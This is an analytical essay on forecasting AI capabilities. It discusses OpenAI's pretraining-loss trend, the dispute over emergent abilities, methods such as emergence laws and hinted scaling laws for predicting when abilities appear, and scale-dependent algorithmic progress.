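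Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on three mixes of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), each made up of three datasets that postdate the models' training data. The losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, and the choice of mix barely affected Ivanov's results, so code seems to be a reasonable stand-in for text in general. But losses on the individual datasets didn't always correlate as strongly, and OpenAI's sample is a single dataset from a single company. Open-weight models also can't show how much OpenAI changed its own mix of training text.

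A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also distort the series. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's new tokenizer. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. For example, if the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96, compared with GPT-4's 0.91.

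An uncorrected tokenizer change of this kind would hide some of the decline in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It couldn't produce the 2026 drop unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. In the 5% example, the true decline before the break would be roughly 0.035 a year, and the speed-up would be about fourfold. Ivanov avoided the problem by adjusting the losses so that they don't depend on the tokenizer.

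I am much more confident in the direction of the change than in its size, a factor of seven. OpenAI tested every model in its series on the same code, so a small sample is unlikely to produce a large drop by chance, and Anthropic's curve bends the same way on different text.

### Models with similar loss and very different abilities

GPT-4o and o3 are a useful test of how well pretraining loss predicts a finished model's capability. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3, a reasoning model, in April 2025. Both dates fall in the flat part of the loss series, where METR's fitted line drops by only 0.02 over eleven months. But the gap between the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index was large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of mid-2024, scores 130, so GPT-4o was at or below roughly that score. o1, the predecessor of o3, had already reached 141. At the pace before reasoning models, a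 gain of eleven points or more would have taken well over a year.

A forecaster watching loss would have had no warning of this jump, and the timing suggests why. The base models that OpenAI used for its first reasoning models in September 2024 seem to have been only slightly better at predicting code than GPT-4, which it had released eighteen months earlier. If RL needed a base model of a certain quality, then by this measure OpenAI had come close to that quality, or reached it, well before the method worked. The loss trend could at most have shown that a jump was becoming possible. (An uncorrected tokenizer change would weaken this argument, since GPT-4o's base model might then have been better than it looks.)

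Ranking models by pretraining loss can also put them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the models around it, but GPT-5, released six months later in the flat part of the series, was more capable. Ranking by training compute gets this pair wrong too, because neither measure covers the later stages of training.

Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan objects that large-scale RL greatly increased capabilities, as measured by the Epoch index among others, while hardly changing loss. A limit on loss would therefore have missed much of what made models capable. In one sense this was inevitable, because developers measure a base model's loss before RL begins, but the objection matters because the gains from RL were so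 large.

Ivanov's regression puts a number on what loss leaves out. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. For each one, Ivanov measured the loss of the base model and then fitted

index score = constant + a × base-model loss + b × release date

The coefficient b, the yearly gain among models whose base models predict text equally well, was 6.9 index points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. The 52% in the post's title is 6.9 divided by 13.3.

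In the equation, base-model loss and date together explain 90% of the variance in open-weight models' scores. The date coefficient, b, combines the effects of better RL, more computation at answer time, training aimed at the benchmarks and anything else that changed over those eighteen months. Base models also improved over that period, and with 19 models it is hard to separate the effect of that improvement from the effects of the other changes. When Ivanov made more drastic changes to the analysis, such as using models from only one developer, the result moved more, but 52% stayed within the error bars each time.

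Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, probably much more than half of OpenAI's progress came from outside pretraining, because loss barely moved while capabilities rose steeply. That share may have been lower in 2026. It seems to depend on where a developer puts its effort, so a figure from one period may not apply to the next.

Ivanov also concludes that, if the result holds for closed models, a cap on base-model loss could at most halve the speed of progress. A cap would give developers a reason to make their loss look worse than it is. In Ivanov's deliberately silly example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to something that occurs, but it could still be extremely capable. Loss figures may therefore become less informative for forecasters if regulators start to rely on them.

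### Why the capability indices did not break in 2026

If loss were a good leading indicator, its sharp fall in 2026 should have shown up as faster progress on benchmarks. On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR published a research note on why it apparently hadn't. As Techkoll reports, neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a break at the corresponding time. The mismatch runs the other way for 2024, when the Epoch index sped up while OpenAI's loss stayed flat. (That break was specific to OpenAI, according to nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread open since 2024, and Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025.)

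The METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well the base model predicts text and in how well the finished model uses additional output tokens. A model that can follow a long chain of reasoning, notice a mistake and try another approach gains more from writing 50,000 tokens than one that loses track after 2,000. Loss captures little of this second ability, because it measures how well a model predicts one token at a time in text that somebody else wrote. The two capability indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores reflect both abilities.

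On this view, OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 came mainly from better use of output tokens, and in 2026 more of it came from better base models. The index could have stayed on a straight line if gains from token use slowed as gains from base models sped up. That timing would be somewhat coincidental, but less surprising if OpenAI moved people and chips from RL back to pretraining.

METR describes such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its research reports, and the explanation is a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by limiting every model to the same small number of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, the speed-up of 2024 should then shrink and a break in 2026 should appear. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the coding benchmark that allows only five submissions, which is some evidence for the hypothesis. But limiting attempts isn't the same as limiting tokens,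 and recent RL training may not have focused on that kind of setting.

A simpler possibility is that a given change in loss doesn't always correspond to the same change in the index. The index's scale comes from an assumed logistic curve, while loss is based on the logarithm of a probability, so a trend that is straight on one scale could bend on the other even if a single underlying ability drove both. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o and o3 differ so much in capability at almost the same loss, but it is a reason not to expect breaks in the two trends to match in size.

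Better base models could also produce gains later, once developers have trained them with RL. One controlled study in chess links a base model's loss to how well RL then works on it. If the same holds for language models, the 2026 drop in loss could still be an early sign of gains that had not yet appeared in the indices. It is too soon to tell, since the fast decline had lasted less than a year when OpenAI published the series.

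### Whether anyone predicted the levels

Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss on its vertical axis. This seems to be true of the public record. OpenAI did predict GPT-4's results on part of a coding test before training finished, but it extrapolated from smaller models that could already solve some of the problems. Nobody seems to have published a forecast that a model would start producing new mathematics at a loss of 0.76, or at any other value.

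The remark is weaker as evidence that such forecasts are impossible, because people outside OpenAI had almost no chance to attempt them. The axis shows loss on a private codebase, and OpenAI had published very little about it since GPT-4. Researchers have had better opportunities with open-weight models, whose loss anyone can measure.

OpenAI's staff had the loss figures for every model, knew what each one could do and had good reason to want to know what was coming. Even Pachocki, who probably has better information about this than almost anyone, published a range for the next set of abilities but couldn't say what they would be.

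## Locating the point at which an ability appears

Researchers working with open-weight models have tried to predict the loss or compute at which a specific ability will appear. Their attempts grew out of a debate over whether abilities appear suddenly at all.

### Emergent abilities and the dispute over them

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues introduced the usual term, "emergent ability", for an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the smaller models' results. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that Wei's list has 137 of them. Three-digit addition is a typical case. A model with 6 billion parameters gets 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%.

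Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the answer earns credit only if all ten are right. If errors on different steps are independent, the expected score is p^10. A per-step accuracy of 0.5 gives a score of 0.1%, 0.8 gives 11%, and 0.95 gives 60%. Improving from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore adds 11 points, while improving from 0.8 to 0.95, half as large a change, adds 49. On a test of 100 problems, a model would usually score zero at a per-step accuracy of either 0.3 or 0.5, so an improvement from one to the other would usually go unnoticed.

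The addition results look much less sudden from this angle. If a model has to get three digits right independently, its accuracy per digit is the cube root of its score, which comes to 22%, 43% and 93% for the three models. Scores rise about three times as fast per tenfold increase in size above 13 billion parameters as below, while accuracy per digit rises more slowly. (Carrying makes the digits depend on each other, so this is only a rough check.)

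Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar point by rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic with token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to correct an answer. The curves became much smoother. Berti and colleagues doubt that this measures arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 when asked to add 4237 and 5487, it is one token away from the correct answer, 9724, but wrong by 7,000. They also object to Schaeffer and colleagues' test for emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. The test counts a result as emergent only if the full range of scores is more than 100 times the median gap between successive models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

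Wei and colleagues found that some jumps remain even when answers receive partial credit, including those in modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and still saw jumps on MMLU when they scored the probability given to the right answer. The jumps came at about the same pretraining loss regardless of model size. Several of the forecasting methods below therefore measure scale by loss instead of compute.

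Sun and Wang (2025) looked for sharp transitions in two leaderboard snapshots, covering 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found none on any of twelve benchmarks. This is weaker evidence against jumps than it seems, because a curve fitted to thousands of models from many families will rise gradually if each family jumps at a different model size.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that no score curve, smooth or abrupt, can show whether an ability is emergent. On their view, it is emergent only if the network has reorganised internally, so that a simpler description of the network now predicts its behaviour. Forecasters can mostly leave this question open, because a forecast depends on whether something measurable changes before the score does. Schaeffer's argument is encouraging here, since per-step accuracy might extrapolate well even where the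 score doesn't. But most users care about the whole answer, and a small error in forecasting per-step accuracy becomes a larger error in the predicted score. On a ten-step task, forecasting a per-step accuracy of 0.92 when the truth is 0.95 gives a predicted score of 43% instead of 60%.

### Runs that differ only in random seed

Models of the same size can differ in whether they have an ability, though both sides of the dispute assumed they could not. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. When tested on longer numbers than any in training, the models at many sizes fell into two groups, one that had learned a general procedure and one that had not.

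The most common score jumped at a particular model size, much like the curves in the emergence literature, but the share of runs that succeeded and the average score among successful runs both rose gradually. The one abrupt underlying change came at three layers, the smallest size at which any model succeeded. Success became the usual outcome only at much larger sizes. Someone who trained one model at each size could have seen either a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds, and would probably have overestimated the smallest size that can learn the task.

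Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they repeated the analysis with a continuous error score, which gives partial credit. They also found them in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after randomly resetting its last attention layer and output layer and training 80 copies on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero. At 10% MMLU, some copies stayed near zero and others reached the guessing rate of 25% or more. Above 20% MMLU, every copy scored around the guessing rate or better. A model three times the size reliably did so with 10% MMLU.

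These results come from toy tasks and partly reset models, and the MMLU result largely reflects learning to answer in the right format. Nobody can afford to pretrain a frontier model 80 times to see how much the results vary across seeds. If they vary widely, the best possible forecast for a single large run is a probability. The training loss would not make that forecast more precise, because in the same MMLU experiments the loss formed one smooth cluster across seeds while the ability formed two.

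Changes inside a network might predict when an ability will appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in seed and found that they learned to copy repeated sequences between step 5,650 and step 7,400. A simpler attention pattern, which the copying mechanism needs, formed about 975 steps earlier, and its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned to copy. The best signal based on loss gave 50 steps of warning. This is one researcher's result on tiny models, for an ability whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out.

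### Predicting an ability from other benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index places every model on a single scale of ability. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used three scales and asked whether a model's position on them predicts when it will acquire an ability that weaker models mostly lack.

They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families and ran a principal component analysis, which looks for the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three factors explained about 97% of the variation. The first, a sort of general ability, explained nearly 80% on its own, and the others put extra weight on reasoning and on programming. Within each family, the main factor rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

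S = u × log(C) + v

Here u and v differ between families, because some developers get more out of their compute than others. The second equation links the factors to the new task and has the same form for every family:

ln(score/(1 − score)) = w₀ + w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃

This is the logistic curve from the capability index with three abilities instead of one. Because all families share the weights w, a forecaster can pool dozens of models to get many points along the curve. A single family would provide only three to five, and with that few, a steep but smooth rise can easily look like a break.

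To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it only to models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of Llama 2 7B, and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones on BIG-Bench tasks from Wei's list. The predictions were accurate for unscrambling words and for questions in Persian, and much better than predictions from compute alone. The team also took the step, rare in this literature, of publishing their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checking them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas held up, but the scores of very strong models mostly fall on the upper part of a curve, where a moderate error in locating the bend makes little difference.

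Some of the weak models in the fit already scored above zero. On two arithmetic tasks, so many were near a perfect score that Ruan and colleagues cut the compute limit to a quarter to make the test harder. They say they can often forecast a transition from models that score only slightly above chance. Such forecasts are useful, but the ability has already begun to appear in those models.

The method also identifies only how good a model must be in general before it can do the task. To predict when a model will be that good, a forecaster still needs a compute trend and a family's u and v.

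### Fine-tuning small models to bring the transition forward

When every existing model scores at chance on a task, there is no trend to extrapolate. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) addressed this by fine-tuning weak models on the task. Fine-tuned models start to succeed at a higher pretraining loss than they otherwise would, and more fine-tuning examples raise that threshold further, so that weaker models succeed. They measure how the threshold changes with the number of examples, then extrapolate to zero examples to predict the loss at which models will succeed without fine-tuning.

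They describe the transition with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. The emergence law describes how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^p + c

To fit the formula, Snell and colleagues used checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OpenLLaMA's 3-billion-parameter model, which spared them training a series of models from scratch. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on random subsets of the task's training examples, some with only a few hundred, and fitted all the constants jointly to the resulting scores. They then set D, the number of fine-tuning examples, to the handful of worked examples in a normal test prompt. This gives the predicted E, the point at which the ability appears,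 for a model without fine-tuning. They located the actual transition using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which they had left out of the fit.

On all four benchmarks Snell and colleagues tried, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true value, which met their criterion for success. That margin is fairly generous. In a later forecast, they equate 0.15 nats with going from a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model to one with about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats corresponds to a two- to threefold difference in model size. The rate may be different for OpenLLaMA, and in many cases the error was far below 0.1 nats.

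### Lead times

Snell and colleagues then removed the strongest checkpoints one by one until the predictions failed. The lead time is the compute of the first model that shows the ability divided by the compute of the strongest model that the forecast needed. To convert it into months:

months = 12 × ln(lead in compute)/ln(yearly growth)

The table uses Epoch AI's trend of 4.8-fold yearly growth in training compute, and the low and high estimates of growth in effective compute. CoLA tests whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning.

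| Benchmark | Lead in compute | Months at 4.8-fold growth | Months at tenfold growth | Months at thirtyfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3× | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| GSM8K | 3.9× | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| CoLA | 2.3× | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9× | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The last two columns are probably the better guide, because under the emergence law the transition occurs at a particular loss, which depends on effective compute. The longest lead on GSM8K is also a little uncertain, because one prediction failed between two that succeeded.

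Even these figures assume that the forecaster can fine-tune the strongest model and starts on the day it finishes pretraining. An outsider who has only open-weight models loses as many months of warning as those models trail the frontier. Developers also raise compute in jumps. If the next model uses five times the compute of the last one, an ability forecast with a fourfold lead in compute arrives in that next model, and the warning lasts only as long as the model takes to train.

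Forecasts reach much further ahead for abilities that small models already show. Snell and colleagues contrast their fourfold lead in compute with the thousandfold lead of OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4. If compute grows 4.8-fold a year, a thousandfold increase takes about four and a half years.

### Separating easy questions from hard ones

A benchmark's average score can stay flat while scores on its easy and hard questions move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped the questions in six multiple-choice tests by difficulty and plotted each group separately for 56 models. As models got larger, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell, and rose again. At smaller scales the two patterns roughly cancelled out, and the overall score began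 to rise sharply at about the point where performance on easy questions started its second rise.

One of the hard MMLU questions, which asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics, shows how a larger model can do worse. A model must have learned something about heat before the option that would be right without the "doesn't" can mislead it. Small models gave that option an average probability of 29% and gave the correct option 18%, below the 25% of blind guessing.

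Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. They take only the models below the transition and score them by the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the right answer, which shows changes that accuracy misses. They divide the questions into three groups by these models' scores. They fit a quadratic curve in log compute to the hard group and a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy group, extend both past the transition, and average them. They then convert the result back into accuracy using a straight line fitted to the same models. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise in accuracy, which an ordinary logistic fit missed entirely.

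I would put less weight on this method than on the other two. Wu and Lo located the transition by eye, using models on both sides of it, so they decided which models counted as "before" with knowledge that a real forecaster wouldn't have. A fifth-degree polynomial can also take almost any value outside the range of the data, and they chose the polynomials' degrees because they already expected these shapes. Still, it seems right to check whether some of a benchmark's questions show a trend before concluding that the benchmark has none, and this check doesn't depend on the polynomials.

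Wu and Lo criticise earlier methods on similar grounds. They note that most of these methods include models already past the transition when fitting the curve, and so don't predict emergence in the strict sense.

### Giving small models part of the answer

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) has so far given the earliest forecasts of abilities for which scores are still near zero. It makes a benchmark easier by degrees, for example by showing the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of its words masked. A model that never solves a problem without help may solve it with half the words visible. The Delphi base models score near zero on GSM8K up to about 10^22 FLOP of training compute, but with half the solution visible, models trained with a thousandth of that compute score above 7%.

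More help turns out to act much like more compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore fit one curve to both, where σ is the logistic function:

score = σ(β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃)

H is the amount of help, and the ratio β₂/β₁ measures how much compute one unit of help replaces. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a model working alone. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling.

The method used Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. The prediction was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error by only a point. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

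A thousandfold lead in effective compute would give forecasters three years even if effective compute grew tenfold a year, far more than fine-tuning offers. But the Delphi models all come from one training recipe, and no developer keeps its recipe fixed for three years. The 3-point result also relied on a second, stronger model that had been given the solution and influenced each word the Delphi models wrote. The simpler hints need only a worked solution, so a forecaster could use them on any task that a person can already do.

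### Whether downstream scaling laws hold

All these methods assume that scores on a task follow some regular curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

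Scores on the same task could also scale differently from one experiment to another. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down with scale in one research group's experiments and followed a clean curve in another's, where the test offered a different number of answer choices. On other tasks, changing the text used to measure loss changed which of two training datasets looked better. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check for a regular trend in their own setting before relying on one.

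Later work is more positive, mostly for tasks where models already score above chance. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, with an average error below 3 points. The fit leaves out every run less than 5 points above chance because those scores were too noisy, so it covers only models in which the ability has already begun to appear, and a forecast of emergence would have to predict that point. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its past scores and its loss on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, against 3.6 for logistic curves. Using individual tokens makes sense if, as in the earlier example of program code, a few hard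 tokens carry most of the information about ability.

Some of the irregularity may come from badly trained small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tuned models with as few as 4 million parameters and found that the loss followed a scaling law only if they searched hard for good training settings, such as the learning rate. They saw no such law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. Larger models were much less sensitive to these settings, so a researcher who tunes too little will underrate small models in particular, which could make an ability look as if it needs more scale than it does.

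Loss is a dependable guide to ability mainly when the training data stay the same. Elhady and colleagues (2025, described in the survey by Berti and colleagues) continued training Llama 2 7B on Basque, once with Basque text alone and once with 20% English mixed in. The two versions ended up predicting Basque equally well, but the one with English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests within 2,000 training steps, while the Basque-only version never made a similar gain. The Basque-only version had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which didn't show up in its loss on Basque text. A loss threshold used for forecasting may therefore be wrong once the data mix changes.

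### Abilities that no model has shown

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns abilities that researchers already knew would appear. Snell and colleagues chose four benchmarks on which larger OpenLLaMA models had succeeded. Van Adrichem and colleagues left out of their main results any case where every model in a family scored zero, reasoning that predicting zero is trivial. That choice is reasonable for comparing two methods, but it excludes the cases that would reveal false alarms. So there is hardly any evidence on how often these methods would predict an ability that then fails to appear.

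Howe measured false alarms, and the result is a reason for caution even though the models were tiny. In one artificial language, the early attention pattern was useful whether or not a model could go on to learn copying. All ten models that Howe had prevented from learning to copy set off the alarm. Adding a second condition removed the false alarms, but choosing that condition required knowing how the ability works.

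Snell and colleagues made one forecast of an ability that the models they tested did not yet have. On APPS, a difficult set of programming problems, LLaMA 2's 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16% and the smaller ones 0.04%. Using the emergence law, they predicted that performance would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the forecast, which applies only to a larger model trained on LLaMA 2's data. Newer models do far better at programming, but their developers changed the data and training methods as well as the size, so their success neither confirms nor refutes the forecast.

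That problem will come up in most real cases. The emergence law predicts what a larger base model will do when the recipe stays the same, so it would not have predicted a jump like o1's.

The forecaster must also be able to write the test. Fine-tuning requires examples of the task, and hints require solutions or at least a stronger model to supply the help. This is not a major obstacle for school mathematics or for many dangerous skills that human experts already have, but it excludes problems nobody has solved, such as the new mathematics that Pachocki connects with a loss of 0.76, and abilities nobody has thought to test for. Snell and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning will work as well on long tasks that combine many skills.

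For a named task with known solutions and a stable recipe, forecasting one model generation ahead seems realistic, and hints may allow forecasts further ahead. I would trust such forecasts more if developers published them before each large run, including for tasks they expect the model to fail. Ruan and colleagues showed that this is practical with public models. A few years of published forecasts would let us estimate the false-alarm rate, which is still unknown.

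## Improvements that pay off only at large scale

Forecasts from small models work best when the training recipe stays the same. But developers keep changing the recipe, and because large runs are expensive, they mostly compare changes on small models. This can lead them to choose the wrong change, because some changes are scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit grows with compute. Some of these may even make a small model worse.

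### How one method overtakes another

Suppose an old method and a new one each follow a power law:

L₁ = A₁ × C^(−α₁)

L₂ = A₂ × C^(−α₂)

L is the part of the loss above the floor set by the text's unpredictability, and C is training compute in units of 10^18 FLOP. A is the value of L at 10^18 FLOP, where C equals 1, and is unrelated to the efficiency factor A in effective compute. The exponent α sets how fast L falls as compute grows. The new method starts out worse, so A₂ is larger than A₁, but it improves faster, so α₂ is larger than α₁.

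The curves cross where L₁ equals L₂. Rearranging A₁ × C^(−α₁) = A₂ × C^(−α₂) gives C^(α₂−α₁) = A₂/A₁, so the crossover is at

C* = (A₂/A₁)^(1/(α₂−α₁))

If the new method's loss is 20% higher at 10^18 FLOP and the exponents differ by 0.02, C* is 1.2^50, or about 9,100 units. That is 9 × 10^21 FLOP. Small changes in the exponent gap move the crossover a long way:

| Exponent gap | New method's loss at 10^20 FLOP | Crossover |
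|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 7% higher | 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 0.020 | 9% higher | 9 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 0.015 | 12% higher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP |

At 10^20 FLOP, the three cases look similar, and the new method does worse than the old one in all of them. But the last crossover, where the new method overtakes the old one, requires about 130 times as much compute as the first, or about three years of growth at the recent rate of fivefold per year.

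Telling the cases apart takes very precise measurements. If a researcher compares the methods at 10^16 and 10^18 FLOP, and the measured ratio of their losses is 1% too high at one scale and 1% too low at the other, the estimated exponent gap is off by 0.02/ln(100), or about 0.004. That error is most of the distance from 0.02 to either of the other values in the table.

### Why a gradual crossover can still produce a jump

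The usual measure of a method's value is its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match a run that uses the new one. For two power laws with the same floor,

gain = (C/C*)^((α₂−α₁)/α₁)

The gain is exactly 1 at the crossover, C*, so a developer who switched methods there would see no change in loss, only slightly faster improvement afterwards. With α₁ at 0.07 and a gap of 0.02, the gain is 1.9 at ten times the crossover compute and about 7 at a thousand times.

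A jump happens when developers switch to the new method late. If nobody tries it until compute is a thousand times past the crossover, the whole sevenfold gain arrives at once, equivalent to about fifteen months of compute growth at the recent pace. A forecaster therefore has to guess when developers will notice a method, which the curves don't show, as well as the compute level at which it overtakes the old one.

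Researchers have reported reversals of this kind. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) compares models that turn text into numerical summaries for tasks such as classification. An older design, Electra, has tended to do better at small scales, but the paper's own design, CrossBERT, was clearly better at a billion parameters. Electra's training was prone to collapse at that size without careful tuning, so instability may have contributed to the reversal, along with a difference in how quickly the two designs improve with scale. In robot control, *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) found that plain regression performed best relative to other methods in the smallest models and gained less than they did from added capacity.

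### How much of past progress depended on scale

Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for that figure one innovation at a time.

The first experiments were ablations, which swap one component of a modern design for its older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. On a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, most of the gains were small. A newer activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a better way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from changing the position of the normalisation layers,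 which keep signals inside the network at a stable size.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates for four changes made since 2017 gives a 3.55-fold gain, but reversing all four at once showed a combined gain of only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old component performs worse in a modern design than in its original one, which would make ablations overstate what each invention added. All the changes together, including the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain at this scale.

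That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so the team tested whether the gains grow with compute. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the leading type of language model before 2017, with sizes ranging from 1.6 million parameters up to 20–29 million. The fitted exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for a Transformer without the four later changes, so those changes hardly affected it. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about eightfold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to 2017 compute levels gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

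Putting the fitted coefficients into the formula for C* also shows that the two curves cross at roughly 10^13 FLOP, about a tenth of a second's work for a single V100 chip and far less than anyone uses to train a language model. Taken literally, the fit implies that the Transformer was better at every practical size, by a margin that grew with scale. A scale-dependent improvement can therefore help at small scale too. A small experiment could have shown that this one was promising, but would have badly understated its value.

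The other scale-dependent change was a rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into parameters. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed with its Chinchilla model that the two should grow in equal proportion. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the newer rule gains almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP, a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 and a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, their figure for 2023. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 rule partly to the small size of the models behind it, and at that scale the error made little difference.

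In the current version of the paper, the total gain by 2023 is 3,360-fold. The move to Transformers contributes a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for gains that multiply. At 10^16 FLOP, total progress over the same period might be only twentyfold. The first version had larger numbers but the same pattern. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, that version put the gain at 21,400-fold along the historical path of compute and 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 FLOP.

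These totals rest on a long extrapolation. The largest experiments used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. If the exponent gap between Transformers and LSTMs were up to 25% larger or smaller, with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. The scale-dependent share stays above half throughout that range, so it is much more reliable than the total. The weakest point is probably the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better tuning at every size might narrow the gap.

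The share could also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts models with a constant twofold gain. Forethought, a research group, cites two later studies, one that puts the gain at sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at twentyfold at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain rises with compute.

This makes it harder to treat algorithmic progress as a single number, as effective compute does. Under Gundlach and colleagues' twofold figure, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models has a constant advantage over ordinary Transformers, but its advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year without any new inventions. Anyone who projects that 63% forward as if it came from new ideas, independent of compute, will be too optimistic if compute growth slows.

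Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that a limit on compute would hold back the discovery of such methods as well as their use, because researchers may not recognise an innovation that looks modest in small tests until they have spent a lot of compute on it. They also raise the possibility of algorithms that hurt small models but would help large ones, though their own experiments contain no example.

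### Whether small runs give enough warning

Josephson (2025) went further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, claiming that the largest past advances could not simply be scaled up from small versions and needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Josephson attributed perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to these advances. The article drew on *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which Josephson co-wrote. That study called an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at low compute but helps a lot at high compute. From published results, it classified the Transformer, mixture-of-experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent.

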